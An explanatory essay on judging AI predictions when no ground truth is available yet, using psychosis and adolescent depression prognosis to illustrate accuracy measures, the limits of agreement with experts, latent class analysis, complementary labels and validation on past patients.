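# Verifying AI claims when human experts have no ground truth

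## What it means to lack the answer when it is needed

Verifying an AI system's answer means comparing it with the ground truth, the fact that makes the answer right or wrong. This is often easy. A bilingual reader can check a translation, and an accountant can redo a sum. But people also ask AI systems questions for which no expert has the ground truth when someone must act, such as whether a troubled nineteen-year-old will develop psychosis or who will win an election two years away. The overseer, meaning the person or institution that must decide whether to accept the answer, then has to find some other reason to trust or reject it.

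*Deep learning reveals a neurocomputational mechanism predicting depression risk in adolescents* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is an example from psychiatry. It used brain scans taken at age 19 to predict symptoms at 23. The scans came from IMAGEN, a study that follows adolescents in several European countries, and were taken while participants watched short films of faces, some of which turned angry. One neural network compressed each person's response to the angry faces, in a set of visual brain areas, into 256 numbers. A second network, trained to recognise emotions in faces, had an adjustable setting for how strongly general concepts of emotion shaped its coding of the picture. At high settings, it more often mistook neutral faces for angry or sad ones. Each participant got two scores for how closely their 256 numbers resembled the second network's internal code, one at its best settings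 and one at settings that were too high. The predictor combined these scores with sex, scanning site, handedness and a questionnaire on family stress.

Lu and colleagues tested it on 725 people who had no clinically relevant emotional symptoms at 19. The outcome was a questionnaire score, not a psychiatrist's diagnosis. At 19, that score combined 33 self-report items, 8 about depression and the rest about anxiety, phobias and eating disorders. "High risk" at 23 meant a score in the top quarter of the sample, so about a quarter of people would be labelled high risk however healthy the sample was. "No clinically relevant symptoms" at 19 meant only that the probability of each disorder, estimated from the questionnaire, was below 50%, so these people could still have been fairly distressed.

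The predictor reached an AUC of 0.771, more than 0.045 higher than the same kind of model without the brain data. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without it; random guessing gives 0.5.) The gain looks smaller on the raw symptom scores, where the share of variation that the model accounted for rose from 18.9% to 20.2%. Most of the predictive power came from information a clinic could collect without a scanner.

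The press reported this as a prediction of depression itself. *Chinese scientists develop ‘brain-reading’ AI model to help predict depression risk* (Du, 2026) described a model that predicted which 19-year-olds were more likely to develop depression, though Lu, interviewed for the same article, spoke of depression-related symptoms. *Brain imaging marker may predict depression risk years before symptoms* (Epocrates, 2026), a summary for clinicians, was more careful, stating that no validated brain-based test of this kind exists and that the findings do not change screening advice.

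Suppose a clinic scans a 19-year-old this month and the predictor puts her in the high-risk group. Her doctor can check that the scan is sharp and that the software ran properly, and he can interview her and form his own opinion. But he cannot check the prediction, because that depends on a questionnaire she won't fill in until the end of 2030. Lu and colleagues could compute an AUC only because their participants had already turned 23.

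### Clinical high risk and transition

Psychosis researchers have a longer history of waiting for such answers. In psychosis, a person loses contact with reality through hallucinations or fixed false beliefs. Most of the research concerns people at clinical high risk (CHR), who are more likely than usual to develop psychosis. Some researchers call this state "ultra high risk" or an "at-risk mental state". Raballo, Poletti and Preti (2026), in *Familial high-risk (FHR) for severe mental illness in clinical high-risk for psychosis*, describe three ways to qualify as CHR. Most people qualify through attenuated symptoms, which are mild versions of psychotic ones. For example, a young man may suspect that his neighbours are plotting against him but still be able to doubt it. Others have had brief psychotic symptoms that went away. About 5% have either schizotypal personality disorder or a family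 history of psychosis, along with poor or declining functioning.

Transition is the onset of full psychosis in a person at clinical high risk. Estimates of how often it happens vary widely. *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* (Bonnett, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) gives about 18% within 12 months as the usual figure, but in the data used to build its model, 359 of 2,909 people (12%) transitioned. It also cites an earlier meta-analysis that found 14% at one year, 25% at three years and 35% at ten. *Multimodal Machine Learning Workflows for Prediction of Psychosis* (Koutsouleris, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) gives an older, widely used figure of 22% within three years. According to *The electroencephalography protocol for the Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia Program* (2025), the earliest studies reported 40–50% over two to three years, while recent large studies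 find 15–20%.

Some of this spread comes from how long the studies followed people. Pooling 93 studies, Raballo, Poletti and Preti found that 8% had transitioned by six months and 37% by four years. Their estimates fall again after that, which cannot happen within one group of people, so the longest studies must have enrolled a different mix of patients. Some of the spread also comes from how dropouts are counted. In a second meta-analysis, *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers*, Raballo, Preti and Poletti (2026) counted everyone who dropped out as not having transitioned. By that rule, 422 of 2,220 people at clinical high risk, or 19%, became psychotic. Excluding the 496 who dropped out raises the share to 24%.

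In that second meta-analysis, the pooled estimate of transition was 14.7% for people at clinical high risk and 1.6% for people who sought help at similar services but did not meet the criteria. These estimates weight the studies differently from a straight count. The high-risk label is therefore informative, even though most people who receive it do not transition. According to the electroencephalography protocol, 20–30% of those who do not transition lose their symptoms over two to three years, and another 30–40% keep them.

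### Four ways of lacking the answer

"There is no ground truth" can describe at least four situations, and what helps in one may be useless in another.

The answer may arrive late, as it does for the 19-year-old in the scanner. The remedy is to wait, or to use old records where the outcome is already known. But the wait has to be longer than most studies last. *Predictors and Moderators of Long-Term Outcome of Persons at Clinical High Risk* (2025) describes an effort to find 2,184 people who took part in North American studies between 1999 and 2018. Of the first 504 whom the researchers reached, 18% had developed psychosis, and only half of those had done so while the original studies were running. If a model had given the other half a high risk, its predictions would have looked wrong when the studies closed, even though those people developed psychosis some years later.

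Sometimes acting on the answer changes it. In five studies with 735 participants, Bonnett and colleagues found that the odds of transition were about half as high among people who received cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment. Suppose a model rates a patient as high risk, the clinic offers her the therapy, and she stays well. The therapy may have worked, or the model may have been wrong and she was never going to fall ill. The clinic cannot tell which from her record alone, however long it waits. It would have to compare her with similar patients it treated differently, ideally in a randomised trial.

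In a dispute about the category, people may have all the facts and still disagree about how to classify them. Koutsouleris and colleagues counted a transition to psychosis when at least one of five symptoms reached psychotic intensity every day for at least seven days, so someone whose voices stopped on the sixth day did not count. Bonnett and colleagues call the point of transition "necessarily arbitrary" and place it, for instance, where someone who half-doubted that others meant harm becomes completely convinced. They also argue that the line is clinically meaningful, and the evidence is decent. In one study, 27 of 33 people who crossed it still met the criteria for psychosis a year later, though in another, only 64% of those who had crossed it met criteria for a current or lifetime psychotic disorder at long-term follow-up.

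Psychiatric diagnoses are conventions, and they are still being revised. The main American manual, the DSM, lists attenuated psychosis syndrome (closely related to clinical high risk) only as a condition for further study. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a possible restructuring of the whole manual that would make room for biological markers and for diagnoses at different levels of specificity. A critic in Psychiatric Times (2026) objected that the reforms do not fix the real weakness, the poor validity of the diagnoses. Raters differ even under a fixed convention. Landon (2026) reports in *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis* that clinicians' severity scores for the same patient can be 30 to 50 percent apart. An AI system that disagrees with the recorded diagnosis may therefore have made a mistake, or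 it may have followed a different but defensible convention. An overseer can choose and state a convention, but follow-up cannot show that it was the true one.

In the last situation, experts could check each answer, but there are too many answers or too few experts. Koutsouleris and colleagues note that establishing clinical high risk is laborious and that only specialised services do it. Landon describes software from a Dutch team that measures 88 features of a person's speech, such as pauses and loudness, to tell people with schizophrenia from healthy people. A psychiatrist could assess any one of these speakers but could not realistically assess every caller to a national health line. The natural remedy is to score a random sample of answers against a reference standard, which is whatever a study uses in place of ground truth, such as an expert panel's verdict.

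In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, "scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer correctly judge a more capable AI system. In one such method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge.

In psychosis prediction, the answer can come late, treatment can change the outcome, and the category itself can be disputed, all at once. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

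### Scoring predictions on a hundred patients

Once outcomes are known, we can use several measures of accuracy to answer different questions. Suppose a model has sorted 100 people at clinical high risk into three bands, and 20 of them go on to transition, roughly the rate that recent studies find over two or three years.

| Stated risk | Patients | Transitioned | Did not transition |
|---|---|---|---|
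| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 4% | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Suppose the clinic flags everyone with a stated risk of 20% or more, which is 50 people. Sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome who were flagged, is 90% (18 of 20). Specificity, the share of people without the outcome who were not flagged, is 60% (48 of 80). The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, is 36% (18 of 50). If the clinic flags only the 60% band, sensitivity drops to 60%, specificity rises to 90% and PPV rises to 60%, even though the model is the same. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 75% at both thresholds.

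PPV is the figure that matters most to a flagged patient, and it depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Raballo and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of help-seekers who do not meet the high-risk criteria transition to psychosis. If the first rule, with its 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, were applied to 1,000 such people, it would flag about 14 of the 16 who will become psychotic and about 394 who will not. PPV would fall to about 3.5%.

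Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide, as results from a real study show. Koutsouleris and colleagues combined clinicians' estimates with symptom ratings, cognitive tests, genetic data and brain scans. In a group of 246 patients, some at clinical high risk and some with recent depression, their best workflow correctly identified 22 of the 26 who transitioned and raised 28 false alarms. Clinicians alone identified 16 and raised 33 false alarms. The workflow was a real improvement, but more than half of its alarms were still false (PPV was 44%). Its headline result of 85.9% correct is a balanced accuracy. Its plain accuracy was 87%, lower than the 89% that would come from predicting that nobody transitions.

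AUC does away with the threshold and looks only at ranking. The invented group contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one person who transitioned and one who did not. Count 1 for each pair in which the person who transitioned had the higher stated risk, and one half for each tie:

12 × (72 + 4) + 6 × (48 + 12) + 2 × 24 = 1,320

Dividing by 1,600 gives an AUC of 0.825.

Calibration is agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies. The invented model is perfectly calibrated. Of the 20 people with a stated risk of 60%, 12 transitioned, and the other two bands match as well. Changing the stated risks for the three bands to 90%, 50% and 10% would preserve the ranking, so the AUC would still be 0.825, but patients in the top band would hear that psychosis is nearly certain when their chance is closer to 60%.

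A published risk formula can contain a serious error that the usual statistics don't reveal. Bonnett and colleagues' formula adds a patient's weighted symptom and functioning scores to a fixed number, the intercept, printed as 3.13. For a typical untreated patient in their data, this gives a 12-month transition risk of about 96%, although only 12% of the group transitioned. The positive sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the table for a near-identical version of the model gives −3.19, and a minus sign brings the same patient's risk to about 4%. With either sign, the model's AUC is 0.68 and its calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are too spread out or too bunched together, is 0.91. An overseer who saw only those two statistics could not tell which version was correct.

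The Brier score does pick up such errors. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for a transition and 0 for none, so that lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the risk stated for patient i and oᵢ is that patient's outcome. The well-calibrated version of the invented model scores 0.115. Giving all 100 patients the base rate of 20% scores 0.160. The overconfident version, with its risks of 90%, 50% and 10%, ranks patients just as well as the well-calibrated one but scores 0.162, so by this measure its probabilities are slightly worse than the base rate.

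### One forecast and one outcome

All these measures need a group of cases. Suppose a clinic tells a patient that her risk of developing psychosis is 60%, and three years later she is well. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because it gave her a 40% chance of staying well. Nor would it have been proved right if she had become psychotic. A single case can contradict a forecast only if the stated risk was 0% or 100%.

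A single patient's outcome is weak evidence. If one model predicts a 60% risk and a second predicts 20%, a transition favours the first model by three to one (0.6 against 0.2), and its absence favours the second by two to one (0.8 against 0.4). Those odds are too weak to justify choosing a medical device. Over many patients, though, the ratios multiply, so a claim about risk can be tested. Among 20 people with a stated risk of 60%, we would expect about 12 transitions, and anything from 8 to 16 would be unremarkable. If the 60% figure were correct and the patients' outcomes were independent of each other, the chance of 4 or fewer transitions would be about one in 3,000.

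Good calibration in a group does not establish anyone's personal risk. The 20 people in the 60% band might each have had a 60% chance of falling ill, or 12 might have been certain to fall ill and 8 safe, if the model did not distinguish between them. The table would look the same in either case.

The group also has to include enough people who had the outcome, because sensitivity is calculated only from them. Koutsouleris and colleagues followed patients at seven sites for up to three years and ended with 26 transitions. One more missed patient would have lowered their best workflow's sensitivity from 84.6% to 80.8%.

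## Why agreement with experts cannot certify a model that beats them

When an outcome is years away, an expert's opinion is the easiest reference standard to get. Researchers show psychiatrists the same cases as the model and count how often the two agree. This works well when the experts are nearly always right. But a model that is better than the experts is marked wrong every time it avoids one of their mistakes.

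Take a yes/no question that experts answer correctly 80% of the time and a model answers correctly 95% of the time. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no likelier to fail on the cases that fool the experts than on any others. The two sides agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

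So the model scores 77% for agreement with the experts. A flawless model would score 80%, and a program that copied the experts, mistakes included, would score 100%. A hospital that bought the product with the highest score would therefore choose the program that copied its experts' mistakes over the flawless model.

Measured sensitivity falls even further when the condition is rare. *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test* defines a gold standard as having a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, and expert panels fall short of that. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people have a disorder, and a panel with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity supplies the labels. The panel finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly labels 98 healthy people as ill. A perfect model flags only the 20 people with the disorder, so it matches 16 of the panel's 114 positive labels, which gives it a measured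 sensitivity of 14%.

An overseer who knew that the experts were right 80% of the time could infer 95% accuracy from 77% agreement, but only if the model's errors were independent of the experts' errors. Without that assumption, the same level of agreement is compatible with a wide range of accuracies. Suppose a model agrees with the same experts on 85% of cases. In the other 15%, exactly one side is right. The model's accuracy is 65% if the experts are right in all of those disagreements, and 95% if the model is.

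In medicine, models and experts are likely to share errors, because a model trained on clinicians' labels learns their mistakes along with their skill. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to assess clinical AI, warns that a model may look accurate in some group of patients because it reproduces past clinical bias. Sometimes a test also overlaps with its reference standard by design. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Diagnostic Scoring Systems for Childhood Tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis, found that most of the scoring systems shared at least one component with the reference standard used to check them.

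An audit of MedCalc-Bench, a widely used benchmark, illustrates how much a flawed answer key can lower a good model's score. The benchmark tests whether language models can compute medical risk scores from patients' notes. Its answer key came from GPT-4 and scripts, not from experts, but a wrong key distorts scores in the same way whoever wrote it. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of a newer model recompute each answer without seeing the original. They concluded that at least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the original ones 20% of the time. The original key made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate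 than they were. Ye and colleagues could discover this because a doctor can recalculate a risk score from its formula, but there is no such formula for a prognosis.

### Expert opinion or outcomes

Much of medical AI still relies on human opinion for its answer keys. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined 789 published evaluations of language models that dealt, at least nominally, with treatment. In 702 of them (89%), the ground truth was a guideline or somebody's opinion. The 789 came from a collection of 4,609 clinical evaluations, of which only 16 were reusable treatment benchmarks that involved real outcomes. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, summarises a report from ARISE, a Stanford–Harvard research network, that found a similar gap. The report cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies in which nearly half used exam-style questions and 5% used real patient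 data. At most 5% could therefore have checked what happened to patients, and the share may be lower, since a study can use real records and still ask a doctor to mark the answers.

Some researchers treat agreement with a panel of experts as the goal. *Artificial intelligence for chordee measurement in hypospadias surgery* proposes to test software that measures curvature of the penis against the median of three blinded paediatric urologists' measurements. The median removes much of the individual urologists' random error, but not a bias that all three share. The paper also mentions 3D-printed models with known angles. These don't represent real surgery, but testing the urologists on them could show whether they tend to err in the same direction.

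Cabitza (2026) calls the way developers establish ground truth perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning, because they assume that correct and objective labels are readily available. *Framework for the evaluation of new tests for tuberculosis infection* ranks agreement with an existing test as the lowest level of evidence, and notes that agreement may be low when the new test is better. It recommends agreement studies only for tests that offer practical advantages, such as convenience, but are not expected to be more accurate. The same rule seems right for AI. Agreement with psychiatrists is a sensible target for the Dutch speech software that Landon describes if the software is meant to do a psychiatrist's job for more people, but it cannot support a developer's claim that a model detects what psychiatrists miss.

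Kaul and Khurshid use data from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, to show how little agreement can establish. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and HealthBench's developers reported that it agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. For 5,105 examples, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed on 66%. If GPT-4.1 was right about every example, the clinicians were right 78.5% of the time. But if GPT-4.1 was wrong wherever the three were not unanimous, it was right only 66% of the time and the clinicians about 88%. The data fit both possibilities equally well, and both depend on the unanimous verdicts being correct, which nobody checked.

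It is also unclear how much of their own experience clinicians put into such labels. In a newer version of the benchmark, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies find that doctors follow guidelines in only 55% to 60% of care. Ignorance or outdated training explains some of that gap, but some of it may be good judgement about particular patients, which a benchmark built on guidelines would mark wrong.

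Kaul and Khurshid prefer patient outcomes as the reference standard, ideally from randomised trials. The main objection is that outcomes are noisy and treatment changes them. If a model correctly flags 20 people and therapy prevents the transition in half of them, the records will show a positive predictive value of 50%, even though the model made no mistakes. A panel that reads the case notes on the first day doesn't have this problem. Kaul and Khurshid also list several weaknesses of trials: some are too small, patients drop out or find out which treatment they are getting, enrolment rules exclude ordinary patients, and the average effect may not apply to any one person. They answer that researchers can model the known flaws in a trial's design, and that data on individual participants allow some conclusions about subgroups.

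One of Kaul and Khurshid's own examples shows the difficulty. A 28-year-old woman had repeated pancreatitis and a variant in the gene that causes cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis went away. When Google's Gemini used the drug's official label to check possible answers about its effectiveness, it accepted "ineffective" as correct. The label leaves out unapproved uses because it exists to limit what the manufacturer may advertise. When Gemini also had the case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty", which Kaul and Khurshid defend. The label was a poor standard for judging the answers, but one patient's recovery is also weak evidence, since she might have improved anyway.

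Outcomes are still a better test than expert agreement of whether a model beats experts. Treatment and chance distort outcomes, but a larger study or a randomised comparison can measure those distortions. Reading more cases cannot reveal the mistakes that a panel's members share. The advantage of outcomes is smaller in psychiatry, where an outcome such as transition is itself a clinician's rating, but that clinician has seen the symptoms develop, while the panel on the first day had to guess. For some questions, human judgement is the right standard. Kaul and Khurshid accept it for empathy and adherence to social norms, where there is no further fact for an outcome to reveal.

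### Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement

With three or more raters, the pattern of their disagreements can reveal how accurate each one is, even if nobody knows any of the correct answers. Statisticians call this latent class analysis because it treats the truth as a hidden ("latent") category that influences all the ratings.

The simplest version assumes that each rater is as accurate on cases where the answer is yes as on cases where it is no. Define a rater's skill as c = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If raters i and j make independent errors, then

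2 × (agreement between i and j) − 1 = cᵢ × cⱼ

Now take two experts who are each right 80% of the time and a model that is right 95% of the time. The overseer doesn't know these figures and sees only how often the three agree. The experts agree with each other on 68% of cases, so the product of their skills is 0.36. Each expert agrees with the model on 77%, which gives 0.54. Multiplying the two products that involve the model and dividing by the third cancels out the experts' skills:

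c² for the model = (0.54 × 0.54) / 0.36 = 0.81

The model's skill is therefore 0.9 and its accuracy 95%. The same steps give each expert an accuracy of 80%. So expert labels can certify a model that beats the experts, provided the errors are independent. The algebra would also hold if all three raters were usually wrong, so the overseer must also assume they do better than chance.

The general version drops the assumption that each rater is equally accurate on yes and no cases. Each of three raters then has a sensitivity and a specificity, and with the prevalence of the condition that makes seven unknowns. Three yes/no ratings can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. That is just enough to solve for the unknowns, with none left to check the assumptions. Dawid and Skene (1979) extended the idea to many raters and categories.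 Their method starts with a guess at the true category of each case, estimates every rater's error rates from it, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply them in two populations with different prevalences. There are then six unknowns and six independent frequencies, but each test must have the same error rates in both populations.

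Shared errors can reverse the ranking. Independent experts who are each right 80% of the time would both be wrong on 4% of cases. Suppose that, because they trained on the same textbooks, they are both wrong on 12%, though each is still right 80% of the time. They now agree with each other on 84% of cases and with the model on 77%, as before. The calculation then gives an accuracy of 91% for the experts and 83% for the model, which is the wrong order. If the experts made identical mistakes, it would give them 100% and the model 77%, the same result as treating their labels as the truth. The overseer couldn't detect the problem from the data, because the three-rater model fits perfectly in every case. Adding raters makes it possible to check the fit to some extent, but it doesn't help against a mistake that all of them share. AI models used as extra raters may well share mistakes too.

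Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, aim for less and need weaker assumptions. They look for an upper limit on the average human's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the human upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average human.

The upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy is the square root of their average agreement over all pairs, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. Two people agree at least as often as both are right, and both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, provided that one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. The lower limit on the model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the annotators' combined label, usually a majority vote. This limit holds if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely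 to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. For a yes/no question, that means the model must be right in more than half of those cases.

With five independent experts who are each right 80% of the time, the human limit is 86%. Their majority vote is right 94% of the time, and the model with 95% accuracy agrees with it on 90% of cases, so the model passes. It would have failed against a single expert, with whom it agrees on only 77% of cases.

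Xu and colleagues applied this method to a test in which people and models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average annotator's accuracy could be at most 90.4%, and the best model agreed with the combined labels on 91.9% of 10,000 items. On a five-way sentiment test, the best model reached 59% and the human limit was 79%, so the method could not certify it. Xu and colleagues verified their assumptions on toy tasks where a computer could calculate the true answer, such as picking the most common colour in an image. The assumptions are less safe for the language models, which learned from labels in the same collections and may have picked up the annotators' mistakes. A model that copied the majority vote would have a "lower limit" of 100%, whatever its real accuracy. Xu and colleagues advise users to test the assumptions by collecting some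 true answers, but these aren't yet available to an overseer who has to check a prognosis this month.

Prognosis also breaks the independence assumption, and choosing better raters cannot fix this. Suppose a patient seems at low risk in March but becomes psychotic in November, after an event nobody could have foreseen. Everyone who judged her in March is wrong, however differently they were trained. Latent class analysis of the March ratings would put her in the low-risk class with high confidence. The hidden category it finds is closer to "looks likely to become psychotic" than to "will become psychotic". The same objection applies to a biological marker that predicts better than the clinical rating used to test it. *Conceptual, Regulatory and Strategic Imperatives*, which concerns brain-wave markers for neurodevelopmental disabilities, says that a marker with a long record across disorders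 and therapies might overcome the limits of a subjective rating, but that a single validation study cannot demonstrate this.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Specialists often know that an answer is wrong without knowing which one is right. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's problem is not heart disease but not know what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements, known as complementary labels.

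Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to the field of one specialist. For every question, the organisers choose one of the K specialists at random and ask her only whether the correct answer is the one in her field. If she says yes, they have the correct answer and can score the model as usual. If she says no, they record her answer as ruled out. Because they chose the specialist at random, the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

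The organisers then count how often the model picked the ruled-out option. Call this share q and the model's accuracy A. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out option, because that option is wrong. When the model is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out is 1/(K − 1). Therefore

q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which rearranges to A = 1 − (K − 1) × q

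(Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of how often the model avoids the ruled-out option, which comes to the same thing.)

Suppose 500 questions each have four options, one of which has been ruled out, and the model picked the ruled-out option 40 times. Then q is 8%, and we can estimate the model's accuracy as 1 − 3 × 0.08 = 76% without anyone knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

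This method is less precise than ordinary scoring with the same number of labels. Each unlucky pick lowers the estimate by 0.6 percentage points, while an error in ordinary scoring would lower it by 0.2. To be as precise as ordinary scoring, the method needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels. Here that is 1 + 2/0.76, or about 3.6, so matching 500 ordinary labels would take about 1,800 complementary ones. With only 500 complementary labels, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, compared with just under 4 for ordinary scoring.

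In practice, the specialists would also say yes sometimes. To get 500 refusals with four options, the organisers would need to ask about 667 questions, of which about 167 would get a yes. Those 167 ordinary labels are slightly more informative than the 500 complementary ones. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, which in this example would cut the margin of error to about 5 points. Much of the method's precision therefore comes from specialists who can confirm an answer in their own field.

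The estimate depends heavily on choosing the specialist at random. If experts could choose which option to rule out, they might pick the most absurd one. A competent model would never give that answer, so q would be zero and the estimated accuracy 100%. If they instead ruled out the most tempting wrong answer, and the model's mistakes were all that answer, q would be 24% and the estimate would drop to 28%. If the experts mistakenly rule out the correct option in 5% of cases, and these errors are unrelated to the model's, the estimate falls from 76% to about 66%. Errors in ordinary expert labels also lower a good model's score, but here the effect is K − 1 times as large. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for noisy or biased complementary labels, but an overseer would have to know something about the experts' errors to use them.

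Their experiments confirm that the arithmetic works. They took four multiple-choice benchmarks with known answers, hid the answers and generated complementary labels by computer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels put a small OpenAI model's accuracy at 92.7% on average, the same as the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test, the average estimate was 77%, against 78% from the answer key, but estimates from separate runs had a standard deviation of 12 points. Combining both kinds of label made the estimates vary much less.

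The method struggled when there were many options and the model was weak. Yin and colleagues had a model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On 496 reports, its estimated accuracy was 11% using complementary labels, with a standard error of about 16 points, and 19% using ordinary labels. The model did better at sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, where the two estimates were 69% and 70%. In both tasks, the "specialists" were again a computer that knew the correct labels, so the experiments don't show whether real cardiologists and oncologists rule out options as reliably as the formula requires.

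Yin and colleagues also used the estimates as a training signal. Two programs that automatically search for good ways to organise AI agents used complementary labels to decide which designs to keep. The resulting systems beat hand-made designs on three benchmarks. The comparison somewhat favours the automated systems, because Yin and colleagues ran each program with both the raw share and the corrected estimate, then reported the better result.

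For a yes/no prognosis, the method is just ordinary scoring, because K = 2 and the formula becomes A = 1 − q. Someone who rules out "will develop psychosis" is also asserting "will not develop psychosis", and she would need the ground truth to do that reliably. Adding more outcomes, such as psychosis, bipolar disorder, depression and recovery, would make K larger, but no specialist could rule out any of them for a particular nineteen-year-old today. The cardiologist can say no because heart disease is already either present or absent. Complementary labels are therefore better suited to diagnosis than to prognosis. A neurologist might be able to rule out epilepsy as the cause of a patient's hallucinations, even if she could not say what the cause was or whether the hallucinations would return.

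## Testing on past patients whose outcomes are known

Researchers who cannot wait years for an outcome can test a model on past patients whose outcomes are already known. They give the model each patient's record as it stood on the day of the first assessment, hide the outcome, and have the model predict it. Ideally, a group of clinicians makes predictions from the same records. The researchers then score both sets of predictions against the actual outcomes. Unlike a comparison with an expert panel, this test can credit a model for being right where the experts were wrong.

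A model's accuracy on past patients is a guide to its accuracy on new patients only if they resemble the past ones and the model hadn't already learned something about the past patients' outcomes. Both conditions fail more often than one would expect from published accuracy figures.

### Keeping test patients apart from training patients

A model with many adjustable settings can fit the quirks of the patients it learned from, such as a chance link between blood pressure and recovery. This is called overfitting, and it makes a model look better than it is. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of this effect using five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients and 217 baseline predictors, ranging from symptom scores to blood tests. The models predicted whether a patient's symptoms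 would be in remission after four weeks.

Chekroud and colleagues first tested each model on the patients it was trained on. This is a very weak test, especially since one of the trials had only 99 patients, fewer than the number of predictors.

They then used cross-validation, dividing a trial's patients at random into ten groups, training the model on nine and testing it on the tenth. They repeated this until every group had served as the test group, so each patient's prediction came from a model that had not been trained on that patient's data. They did all this ten times with different random divisions and averaged the results.

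Chekroud and colleagues then did external validation, which means testing a finished model on people from a different place, study or period. They applied each trial's model to the other four trials, which gave 20 pairings. Finally, they trained a model on four pooled trials and tested it on the fifth. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
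|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
| A different trial | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| Four trials pooled, tested on the fifth | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

Cross-validation removed much of the overfitting but still overestimated performance. The ten random groups all came from the same trial, with the same recruitment rules and treatment protocol, so a pattern that held only in that trial also held in the test group.

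Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. The patients may have differed too much between trials, since one trial enrolled teenagers and another older adults. The trials may have lacked important information, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend heavily on the setting. The first reason can't fully explain the failure, because predictions were unreliable even between the most similar trials. The pattern was the same with a second type of algorithm and with three other definitions of improvement.

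These results are about how patients responded to a drug over four weeks, and the models had no brain scans or genetic data, so the results don't show that the onset of psychosis is equally hard to predict. But all five trials came from one drug company and followed similar designs, so ordinary clinics probably differ from one another more than these trials did.

### The PRONIA study

The best-known test of a psychosis model against clinicians is PRONIA, the European study by Koutsouleris and colleagues that supplied the accuracy figures in an earlier section. It appeared online in December 2020. Between 2014 and 2017, seven sites in Finland, Germany, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom recruited 334 patients, half at clinical high risk of psychosis and half with recently developed depression. At the end of the baseline assessment, a clinician answered yes or no to the question "Do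 you think the patient will likely transition to psychosis?" The researchers followed the patients for 9 to 36 months. Twenty-six became psychotic, after about eight months on average.

The clinicians made their predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. The researchers built the models afterwards, in 2019 and 2020, from the stored baseline data. They trained each model on six sites and tested it on the seventh, rotating which site was left out. This is stricter than dividing patients at random, because a model can't improve its score by learning patterns specific to the clinic where it will be tested. They also used nested cross-validation, which chooses the model's settings through a second round of cross-validation inside the training sites, so the test site doesn't influence the settings either.

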